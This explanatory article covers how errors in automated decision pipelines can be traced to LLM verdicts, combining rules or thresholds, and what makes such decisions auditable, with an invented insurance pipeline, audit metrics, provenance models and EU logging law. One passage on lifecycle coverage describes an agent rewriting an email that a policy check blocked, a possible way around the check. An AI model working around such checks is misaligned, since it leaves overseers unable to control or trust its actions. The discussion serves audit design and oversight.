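# Tracing errors in automated decisions to single verdicts and thresholds

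## The parts of an automated decision

An automated decision is an outcome that a computer system reaches for a single case, such as approving a loan, refusing an insurance claim or sending a money transfer to a human analyst. Many of these systems combine several smaller judgments. For example, one model might read the documents, a second might estimate the risk of fraud, and a language model might answer a question about the contract, before a few lines of ordinary code turn the results into an outcome. When the outcome is wrong, the error may come from any of these judgments or from the code that combined them. Tracing the error means finding out which of them caused it in that particular case.

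The insurer Allianz runs a system of this kind, called Project Nemo, in Australia. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven software agents that handle claims for food that spoiled during a power cut. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent checks the policy, the weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions, and a human claims handler decides on the payment.

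### Verdicts, scores and thresholds

A component is any part of such a pipeline that produces an output for a case, whether it is a model, a rule, a retriever (a program that looks up documents) or a person. In Nemo, the weather agent and the claims handler at the end are both components. A verdict is one component's answer to one question about a case, for example "covered: no". A large language model (LLM) given the task of producing a verdict is usually called an LLM judge.

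A score is a verdict in the form of a number. Developers often turn verdicts in words into scores, and *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes a common method. A yes counts as 1, an "unsure" as 0.5 and a no as 0, and the total score is the plain average. Two yeses, one unsure and one no average 0.625, but so do one yes and three unsures, so nobody could tell from the average alone which set of answers produced it.

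An automated system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a value called a threshold, or cut line. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes the chance of rain tomorrow from the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold for probabilities is 0.5, but nothing about rain makes that the right threshold, and a person who minds getting wet more, because they are wearing an expensive suit, might take the umbrella at 0.2.

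An outcome tier is the class in which a case ends. Allianz's pet insurance claims in Germany have at least two tiers. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of these claims without human involvement in 2025, and that its claims systems pass uncertain cases to a human expert.

What remains is the step from the verdicts and scores to the tier. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, write it as

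d = g(o1, ..., on)

where d is the outcome, each o is the output of one component, and g is the combining rule, a fixed function. The o's may depend on one another, since a component can read what earlier components produced, and each may contain some randomness of its own. The function g contains none, and the same outputs always give the same outcome. Chaughule and colleagues audited an experimental pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions, and its combining rule has two thresholds. If a wallet linked to the transaction has a risk score of 0.90 or more, the rule flags the case whatever the LLM judge concluded. A report of suspicious activity requires, in addition, a score of at least 0.70 for the transaction itself.

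Writing the decision in this way shows the parts inside it. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) do the same for models in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, drawing a model first as a single box with input and output wires, and then as a diagram of smaller boxes wired together. They warn that the diagram alone does not make a model understandable, because the inner parts may mean nothing to an outsider, as is typical of single neurons in a neural network. The parts of a decision pipeline are usually more meaningful, because somebody wrote down the question each one is used to answer, even if how it produces the answer remains obscure.

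### An invented claims pipeline

An imaginary insurer can serve to put these parts together. Its pipeline is invented, and so are all its numbers. An agent handles the claims, and for each claim it obtains an output from three components. A document model gives an authenticity score a between 0 and 1. An LLM judge says whether the policy covers the claim, with c = 1 for yes and c = 0 for no. A third model gives a score p, also between 0 and 1, for how plausible the claimed amount is. The combining rule first forms a weighted total:

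s = 0.5a + 0.3c + 0.2p

The agent pays the claim if s is 0.80 or more, sends it to a human reviewer if s is at least 0.60 but below 0.80, and refuses it if s is below 0.60.

Now take a claim that is genuine and that the policy covers, so that payment is the right outcome.

| Component | Question | Output | Weight | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document model | Are the documents authentic? | a = 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
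| LLM judge | Does the policy cover the claim? | c = 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Amount model | Is the amount plausible? | p = 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | | s = 0.89 |

The total of 0.89 is above 0.80, so the agent correctly pays the claim. The margin is the score minus the threshold the rule compared it with, here 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09. A claim with a total of 0.72 has a negative margin of −0.08 at the payment threshold and a margin of 0.12 at the review threshold, so it goes to the reviewer. The margin in a component depends on its weight. The authenticity score a has a weight of 0.5, so it would have to fall by more than 0.18, twice the margin in the total, before the agent stopped paying the first claim.

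The weights add up to 1, so s always lies between 0 and 1. A claim with c = 0 can reach 0.70 at most, so the agent never pays a claim that the judge considers uncovered, though it may well send one to review. With a = 0 the total cannot exceed 0.50, and the agent refuses the claim whatever the values of the other two components. The imaginary insurer's agent refuses claims on its own, whereas Allianz's Australian system sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers.

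Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an LLM agent as a system in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. In a workflow, by contrast, the steps follow code paths that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent's steps vary between runs because the model usually samples its output at random, tools may return different results, and hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. A small difference early on can change the rest of the run, as Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*.

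Two studies have measured this variation. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions over 8,000 runs and found between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions for every ten runs on identical inputs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for the choice and order of tools but only 0.69 for the details entered into them. Both studies are single-author preprints, and Yagubyan's models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that runs varied even when the tools responded consistently. At the invented insurer, the same claim might therefore get a different c or p if it were submitted twice. But applying the combining rule again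 to stored outputs (a replay) will always give the same tier.

### Where a wrong outcome can start

A wrong outcome can start in four places: an input, a verdict, the combining rule or a threshold.

A component can work exactly as intended and still answer wrongly because its input was incomplete or false. In the claims pipeline, that input might be a scan with a missing page. Chaughule and colleagues found a less visible example in their Bitcoin pipeline. They had not set how much text the LLM judge could take in, and the server silently cut off prompts that were too long. When they later reran the same 120 cases with the same model, the judge returned a verdict in every case when it had room for 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but returned none in 70% of cases when it had room for 4,000.

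The verdict may be wrong even when the input is complete. Once the judge in that pipeline received its full prompt, it began to flag transactions, but every flag was on one of the 80 lawful transactions that served as controls, and none was on the 40 harder cases. The judge in this run was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and other models did somewhat better in other parts of the audit.

The rule that combines verdicts can produce a wrong decision even if every verdict is sound. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) presents a released toolchain that assesses business ventures with two pass-or-fail checks. The rule weights them equally and passes a proposal at 0.50. One pass and one fail score exactly 0.50, so a proposal passes even if it clearly fails one check. Whether that is an error depends on what the designers wanted, but improving the checks would not change it. A rule can also make a verdict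 irrelevant. Chaughule and colleagues examined the released code of RiskTagger, a system in which an LLM grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, and found that the code turns every grade into the same final label. When they reran it on 40 addresses, the grade changed for 21, but the label changed for at most one address in each group of 20. The sample is small and the model was not the one RiskTagger's developers used, but the mapping from grades to label is set in the code and does not depend on either.

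Thresholds are strictly numbers inside g, but they should be listed separately because an organisation can change one without changing anything else. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the face-search software of the British Police National Database, which compares a photograph with a collection of stored ones and lists those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the software never listed a candidate for a person who was not in the test database. At 0.8, with the same algorithm and the same images, it did so in 9.9% of such searches for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. But the higher threshold also made the software miss more correct matches. When the database held a photograph of the person, the software ranked them first in 99.91% of searches with no threshold and in 91.9% at 0.9.

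Police chiefs faced this choice with facial recognition. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias in 2024, then reversed the order a month later when forces complained of too few leads. Council documents show that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold. Some of the lost matches will have been false and others correct, but the two percentages do not show how many there were of each.

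### Why accuracy does not locate the error

The usual measure of a decision system is its end-to-end accuracy, the share of cases in which the final outcome is right. It depends only on d. Suppose the invented insurer checks 100 claims by hand and finds that the agent handled 95 of them correctly. The accuracy is 95% whether the five errors came from missing pages, a judge that misread the policy, a formula that gives the amount too little weight, or a payment threshold that is too high. Each cause needs a different remedy. The insurer would have to scan the pages again to fix the first, but would only have to change a number to fix the last.

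The reason is that g maps many combinations of outputs to one outcome. Even the total s is not enough to recover the values that went into it. For example, a = 0.90, c = 1 and p = 0.70 give 0.89, and so do a = 0.78, c = 1 and p = 1. *SETA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in systems with several AI components, gives each component a 1 if its output stays consistent when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and a 0 if not. It then multiplies these numbers to score the whole system, which loses information in the same way. A product of 0 means that at least one component failed, but only the separate factors show which.

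Accuracy also counts a case as a success when a wrong verdict happens to do no harm. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, noted that errors in a pipeline can spread, grow or disappear before they reach the output. They studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model composed candidate captions, and a ranker chose the best. People found 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images satisfactory. The designers could not tell from this figure which component to improve first, and had assumed it was the detector. Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Correcting the ranker improved the result by 27%, the detector by 18% and the language model by 3%.

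In one of their examples, correcting the detector's mistake made the caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear with glasses. With "computer" removed, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely. An engineer who looked only at the final captions would have concluded that the correction had made the detector worse.

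Removing a component and measuring how far accuracy falls does not help explain a particular case either. As Chaughule and colleagues point out, this test gives only the average effect of removing the component. To explain to a customer why the insurer refused her claim, one needs the values of a, c and p, the weights and thresholds in force that day, and an account of where each value came from (its provenance).

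## What makes an automated decision auditable

An automated decision is auditable if a third party can establish from the system's records what the system decided, how it did so, and which component produced each part of the result. If the refusal of the customer's claim is auditable, an outsider such as an ombudsman can work out from the insurer's records whether the document model, the judge or a threshold caused it. Whether a decision is auditable does not depend on whether it is correct.

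### Auditability and related terms

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on LLM agents, distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of examining that evidence, so an audit of a system that is not auditable will find very little.

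Records alone do not make anyone accountable either. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a definition of accountability by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, and the forum can discuss the account and impose consequences. Even good records have no consequences for the insurer if no forum examines them.

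Observability is the ability of a system's operators to follow what it is doing, usually through traces and dashboards. It overlaps with auditability, but operators mostly want to know that the system is running properly. As Nian and colleagues point out, a dashboard may show every prompt and tool name without showing who approved an action or whether anyone has altered the data since.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations help with some tasks, such as improving a model, but argue that problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who deployed it. At the invented insurer, even a perfect explanation of the judge's answer would not show that somebody had set the payment threshold too high.

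### Earlier versions of the idea

In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) argued that observers can be certain of how a program behaves only if its designers built it to guarantee that behaviour. Reading the code is not enough. The Heartbleed security flaw remained for two years in software that anyone could inspect. Testing covers only a small part of the possible inputs. Logs help if the programmers chose to record the right events, but someone can rewrite them to show events that never took place.

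Kroll and colleagues wanted designers to build in what they call procedural regularity, which consists of four guarantees. The system applies the same rule to every case. Its operator fixes and records the rule before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs. If a decision involves chance, no interested party controls the random values.

An LLM judge makes the last two guarantees difficult to meet because it may answer differently when called again. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator can rerun a randomised program until the result suits them. An insurer could do the same with the judge, calling it until it answers "covered: no" and keeping only that answer.

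These guarantees do not require the operator to publish the rule. Publishing it might help people cheat. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes audit logs built from cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes the rule in advance without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof can then show that the operator applied that rule, still without revealing it. But a rule can be harmful even if the operator applies the same one to everyone. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools cannot prevent discrimination by themselves.

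Cobbe and colleagues extended the idea from the program to the organisation around it. They take their term, reviewability, from English administrative law, in which courts review how a public body reached a decision, starting well before the decision itself. A reviewable system has suitable records for every stage, from commissioning and design through individual decisions to their effects. They also coined the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which information is missing because nobody thought to record it, rather than because someone hid it.

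An incomplete record can lead investigators to the wrong source of an error. If the insurer logs the judge's answers but not the document model's scores, investigators will find plenty of material about the judge and none about the document model, so they are likely to blame the judge.

### Five conditions

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor should be able to state at the end of an audit. A complete finding includes the action, its context, whether it complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each of these five parts depends on one condition.

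| Condition | The auditor's question | One metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Record fidelity: of the fields needed to reconstruct an action, the share that the record preserves, averaged over all recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of a run's phases that appear in the record |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of policies for which the record is enough to decide |
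| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with an unbroken chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3 |

A record can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth. Suppose the insurer's log has an entry for every call to the judge, with the time and the model's name but not the prompt or the answer. No action is missing, but if an auditor needs all four fields to reconstruct a call, record fidelity is 0.5. In the Bitcoin pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, even a log of the prompts as sent would have been misleading, because the server shortened them before they reached the judge.

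Lifecycle coverage measures whether a record includes the steps around an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a human approves the second version. If the record contains only the final email, even in full detail, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the check. The insurer that keeps only the judge's last answer has the same gap. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the metric cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

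Policy checkability can fail even when the auditor knows what happened. Suppose the insurer forbids its agent from sending medical documents to outside services. The log records every document the agent sent and where it went, but not the type of document, so the auditor cannot tell whether each transfer was allowed.

Responsibility can't be attributed correctly when the log omits part of the chain of delegation. For example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only that B made the call, B looks responsible for a task that A set and an add-on that somebody else wrote.

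Evidence integrity protects against changes that no completeness check would find. Suppose a software fault made the agent refuse the genuine claim from the first section, which had a total of 0.89. After the customer complains, an employee changes c from 1 to 0 in the database. The total is now 0.59, just below the review threshold of 0.60, so the refusal looks correct. Every field is still present and consistent with the others.

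Nian and colleagues define an agent's run as auditable if its metrics reach minimum values for a given set of policies. They give no guidance on how high to set these minimums. A vendor's claim that a system is auditable therefore means little unless the vendor also names the policies and the minimums.

### One missing field

A policy check in this framework has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the record does not allow a decision ("undecidable", written ⊥). Nian and colleagues prove that the result is ⊥ if at least one field needed to decide the policy is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the policy.

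The proof is short. The auditor needs all of F to decide the policy, but the record lacks a member of F, so the auditor cannot decide it. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters in practice because the gap lies in the design of the record, so it affects every case and logging more cases does not close it.

If the insurer recorded a, c, p, the total s and the outcome tier for each claim, but not the thresholds, an auditor could not always tell whether the agent had followed the policy of paying every claim whose total reaches the payment threshold in force. For example, an auditor might find that a claim with a total of 0.78 went to review. The record would be the same whether the payment threshold was 0.80 that day, in which case the agent complied, or the insurer had lowered it to 0.75 the day before, in which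 case the agent should have paid.

Without the threshold, the auditor also cannot calculate margins or check any policy that refers to the threshold, such as a rule that the agent must not pay claims below it or that a second person must review claims within 0.05 of it. The auditor can still use c and the tier to check a policy that does not involve the threshold, such as never paying a claim that the judge considers uncovered.

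A dated register of threshold changes is a better remedy than inferring the threshold from other claims. If the agent paid everything at 0.76 or above that day and nothing at 0.74 or below, the threshold was presumably in between, but this assumes that the agent applied the threshold correctly, which is what the auditor set out to check. A register is enough because the proposition only requires the field to be somewhere in the record, not in every entry. The dates matter because an organisation may change a threshold and soon change it back, as the British police chiefs did for face searches.

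The proposition covers only rules that a machine can check, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. They leave for future work rules that require judgment, such as one that the agent should not disclose anything that could identify a customer.

### Enough for one question, too little for another

Solozobov (2026) builds this dependence on the question into a benchmark, *DEMM-Bench*. It has eight families of questions about a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, on what basis the system decided, which data and resources it touched, which versions were in use, and how well the evidence is verified. Its 64 synthetic cases consist of eight complete records and 56 that Solozobov damaged in seven ways, for example by removing the policy or making two entries inconsistent about who acted.

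A scorer then assigns the evidence on each question to one of five classes. Applied to the question of which payment threshold the insurer used for a claim, they look like this:

| Class | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | The claim's entry gives the threshold as 0.80 |
| Partial | A register lists 0.80 and 0.75, but without dates |
| Opaque | The entry refers to "rule version 12", whose text is not accessible |
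| Structurally unfillable | The log format has no place for thresholds |
| Conflicting | One entry for the claim gives 0.80, another 0.75 |

The benchmark's answer key has a sixth label, "missing", but the scorer reports such cases as opaque or structurally unfillable. This blurs the useful distinction between a field that somebody forgot to fill in for one case and a format that lacks the field, which makes the question unanswerable in every case.

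A damaged record can contain enough evidence to answer some audit questions but not others. Evidence of who acted was complete in 48 of the 64 cases and evidence of verification in 32, but only eight cases had enough evidence on every required question. Solozobov compared this with simple checks that approve a record if it contains a certain kind of object. Checks for a trace and for a valid schema each wrongly approved 48 cases (75%), and a check for a signed or chained ledger wrongly approved 32. When Solozobov removed only the policy, all three checks approved all eight resulting records, although an auditor could learn from them only who acted and not under which rule.

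These percentages don't measure how often real records are deficient. Solozobov, the author, deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases deficient, so a check that approved everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. Two stricter checks, one for a full set of four kinds of document and one that applied each format's validation rules, made no false approvals. Solozobov's own scorer also made none, but it judged only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly.

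### Protecting the record and what it costs

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels.

- **Level 0 (none).** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1 (append-only).** The system accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. No cryptography ties the entries together.
- **Level 2 (hash-chained).** Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If the employee altered c in one claim, the fingerprint stored in the next entry would no longer match.
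- **Level 3 (signed).** The system also signs entries or batches of entries digitally, so that a third party can verify them without relying on the insurer's own system.

An insurer cannot protect a record retroactively by signing it. A signature applied today shows only that the record has not changed since it was signed, so it would not reveal a change an employee made last week.

To estimate how much auditability slows an agent down, Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a program that some of them developed. It intercepts each tool call before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a human. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is hardly noticeable. The timed steps were extracting the text of the call,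 sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and evaluating the policies. Aegis also chains and signs its records, but signing is not listed among the timed steps, so the measured delay may not include it. Aegis does not meet all five conditions, because it records who carried out a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

### Are the five conditions enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary and that any proposed sixth would either reduce to one of them or, like privacy, only limit how an audit may work. They derive necessity from the five-part finding they start with, so an auditor with a narrower question needs fewer conditions. Checking whether the agent paid the same claim twice, for example, hardly requires a chain of responsibility. They acknowledge that their argument for sufficiency is not a formal proof and that they have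 not yet carried out a complete audit that measures all five conditions on one system.

Their view that record fidelity largely covers interpretability is the least convincing part. It is reasonable for the combining rule, because anyone who has a, c, p, the weights and the thresholds can see why a claim ended in its tier. But even if the record contains the judge's entire prompt and answer, for a record fidelity of 1, the auditor will not know why the model classified the claim as excluded by the policy. The auditor can still establish that the judge was wrong by comparing its answer with the policy document. Interpretability is therefore less important for locating an error than for preventing later ones.

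A record can also be complete but unreadable. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) requires records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. Adding fields to a log never lowers any of the five metrics in the table, so an insurer that listed the threshold among ten thousand irrelevant values would score no worse than one that printed it at the top. Cobbe and colleagues count such excess as a form of opacity, whether or not the insurer intends it.

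The five conditions also do not cover what happened before the run. Records that meet them may show that the threshold was 0.80, but not who chose it, on what evidence, or whether anyone objected. Reviewability includes records of how the threshold was chosen, which an auditor will need if they suspect the threshold rather than the judge.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a rival list: responsibility must be quantifiable, traceable and open to intervention while the system is running. Traceability overlaps with the five conditions, and intervention is a matter of controlling a system rather than auditing it. Quantifiability is the real addition. Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution κ of a party as

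κ = Pr(harm | the run as it happened) − Pr(harm | the run without that party's decisions)

A complete chain of responsibility includes the document model, the judge and the combining rule, but it does not show which component's output made the difference. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor because nobody can observe the second probability directly. But if the combining rule is fixed, an auditor who has the stored outputs can change one of them and calculate the new tier. An auditor can therefore compute quantifiability in such a pipeline from a good record, so the record does not need to store it separately.

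### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) quotes the relevant articles. Under Article 12, these systems must allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and they must support monitoring both after the system reaches the market and during its use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

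These articles state what the logs are for, but Solozobov finds no data model in the Act that translates those purposes into fields. None of the three provisions mentions the threshold in force or the verdicts of individual components, so an insurer might keep logs for years and still be unable to show why its agent refused a particular claim. Solozobov describes the required logs as tamper-resistant, but the passages he quotes neither require this nor set an integrity level. The six-month minimum retention period may also be too short. If a customer complains after seven months, the insurer may already have deleted the log without breaching the rule.

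The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Annex I). Solozobov had given the same dates before the change became law.

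Technical standards may fill in some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, contains requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that it was still a final draft, and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. The European standards bodies plan to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*) and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). If both appear on time, developers will have about six months to adapt their logs before the first high-risk duties apply. Until then, they have to work out for themselves which fields the law implies.

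## What the record of one decision has to contain

Developers can choose a log's fields by starting from the questions an investigator will ask after a wrong outcome and storing whatever is needed to answer them. The result is a decision record, the stored provenance of one decision.

### Provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for provenance called *PROV-DM* (2013). It defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a scanned page or a score. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, a company or running software, bears some responsibility for what happened.

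Seven relations connect the three types. In the claims pipeline, they might look like this for the question of coverage:

| Relation | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Activity and entity | The coverage check uses the policy text |
| Generation | Entity and activity | The coverage check produces the verdict c |
| Derivation | Entity and entity | The verdict c derives from the policy text |
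| Communication | Activity and activity | The calculation of the total uses what the coverage check produced |
| Attribution | Entity and agent | The verdict c comes from the LLM judge |
| Association | Activity and agent | The LLM judge carries out the coverage check |
| Delegation | Agent and agent | The judge acts for the insurer, which keeps some responsibility |

W3C also allows for plans, the sets of steps that agents intend to follow. The combining rule is a plan. Since a plan is an entity, it can have its own provenance, such as who wrote the current version and which earlier version they started from.

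Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, used this vocabulary to explain decisions to customers. Their software turns an application's logs into a PROV trace of each decision, searches the trace for the relevant facts and builds sentences from them. In one of their scenarios, a bank rejects a credit card application after getting a credit report from an outside agency.

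A wrong refusal of this kind may start with the agency's data, which the bank cannot explain from its own logs. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed records that follow the whole chain across organisations, including design choices and the later effects of a decision. Suppose the invented insurer reports its refusals to a fraud register that other insurers consult. If it later pays the customer, the entry remains, and other insurers may already have acted on it. The article sets out the research such records would need but does not test a working system.

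Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing provenance. In disclosed capture, programmers write the recording into the application, so it records only what they thought to include. In observed capture, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records the data flows between programs. Observed capture misses less but can produce an enormous amount of data. In the Bitcoin pipeline from the first section, only capture on the server would have revealed the shortened prompts.

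### Why the order of calls is not enough

Suppose the insurer's log shows that the document model ran at 10:42:03 and the judge at 10:42:05. These times don't show whether the judge's prompt included the authenticity score or only the claim and the policy. A wrong authenticity score could have caused a wrong verdict on coverage only if the judge received it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on LLM agents, therefore distinguishes logs in time order from graphs that connect each step to the steps it depended on.

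*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) constructs both for agents' runs. One graph simply connects each event to the next. The other adds edges according to four rules:

- If one step writes a stored value and a later step reads it, an edge connects them.
- If a tool returns an identifier, such as a transaction number, an edge connects that result to any later call that contains the identifier.
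- Calls that the model issued in one message are each connected to that message.
- A call is connected to its own result.

These rules find data that one step passed to another, but they would miss cases where the model paraphrased a document. A step can also receive data that does not influence its output. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the insurer's record can show that the judge's prompt contained a certain exclusion clause, but not that the clause affected the answer.

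Developers can also try to recover the dependencies afterwards. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs them from logs in time order, but reports that no benchmark of known, correct graphs exists for checking the results. It is safer for each component to record what it read at the time.

With a good graph, an investigator can test what would remain of a conclusion without a particular source. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, demonstrated this with an invented intelligence case in which three lines of evidence, one from a ship's transponder and two from texts, indicated that the ship had been in the United States. When the user switched off everything the ship had reported about itself, the conclusion still had support. When the user also switched off the software that recognised names in the texts,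 it had none. Friedman and colleagues warn that the method depends on every component logging its work soundly, completely and at the right level of detail. Otherwise the results can mislead, because a source that someone forgot to record will seem to have made no difference.

### The record of one refused claim

The invented insurer's agent receives another claim, and this time the judge answers that the policy does not cover it. A complete record might look like this:

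| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form, version 1; two scanned receipts; policy text, edition of January 2026 |
| Document model | a = 0.90; model version 4.1; read the receipts |
| LLM judge | Answer "Covered: no", stored as c = 0; model version 3.2, prompt version 7, temperature 0; read the claim form and the policy text |
| Amount model | p = 0.70; model version 2.3; read the claim form and the receipts |
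| Combining rule | Version 12: s = 0.5a + 0.3c + 0.2p |
| Total | s = 0.45 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.59 |
| Thresholds in force | Payment 0.80; review 0.60 |
| Margins | −0.21 at payment; −0.01 at review |
| Outcome tier | Refused |
| Human override | None |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |

If the record includes the inputs and their versions, an investigator can distinguish a component's mistake from a mistake in its input. If the record gave only the customer's policy number, she would have to look up the policy text. She might find an edition that the insurer introduced after March and compare the verdict with a text the judge never received.

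Without the raw verdicts and scores, she could not tell which component had lowered the total. She also needs the judge's original words, because some programs enter a default value when they cannot read a reply. A recorded c = 0 might therefore mean that the judge answered no or that it returned nothing usable.

Recording the model and prompt versions together helps to establish whether an error began with an update and which other claims it affected. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration change that improved the classification of users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. If the insurer recorded only "prompt version 7", it could not tell whether a problem came from the prompt alone or from its combination with a new model.

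An investigator needs the combining rule to confirm that 0.90, 0 and 0.70 should give 0.59. Recording the rule's version number is enough only if the insurer keeps the text of every version. The investigator also needs the thresholds to check whether a total of 0.59 should have led to refusal. A dated register can supply them, but copying them into each record takes only a few bytes and avoids having to match dates.

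Anyone can calculate the margin from the total and the threshold, but recording it makes searching easier. For example, the insurer can quickly list every refusal within 0.02 of the review threshold and see how many claims were as close as this one. The total should be stored without rounding, because 0.596 would round to 0.60 and make a correct refusal look like a violation of the rule.

The outcome tier records what the agent did rather than what the rule required. If the two differ, the fault lies in the software that carries out the result. The override field shows whether a person changed the outcome. Without it, investigators might search the models for an error that a claims handler made, or credit the agent with a handler's correction.

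Finally, the time connects the decision with events outside the record, such as a server failure or a change of threshold that morning.

### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov, whose paper quotes the EU's logging articles, also proposes a format for such records, the Decision Event Schema. Machine-learning tools usually log model outputs, policy engines log the rules they evaluate, and monitoring tools log the state of the system. He examined more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of this together with information about oversight. His schema has six groups of fields:

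| Group | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions; a hash of the active configuration |
| Decision logic | Rules evaluated, model output, method of combining them, final output |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions that fed into this one; systems that will use the result |
| Decision quality indicators | Confidence, quality of the data, level of risk, thresholds breached |
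| Human override record | Whether a person intervened, who, why, and what the system had decided |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hashes, level of capture, retention period |

Solozobov found no earlier proposal for the boundary group in the sources he examined, but Singh and colleagues argued in 2018 for recording these same connections between systems.

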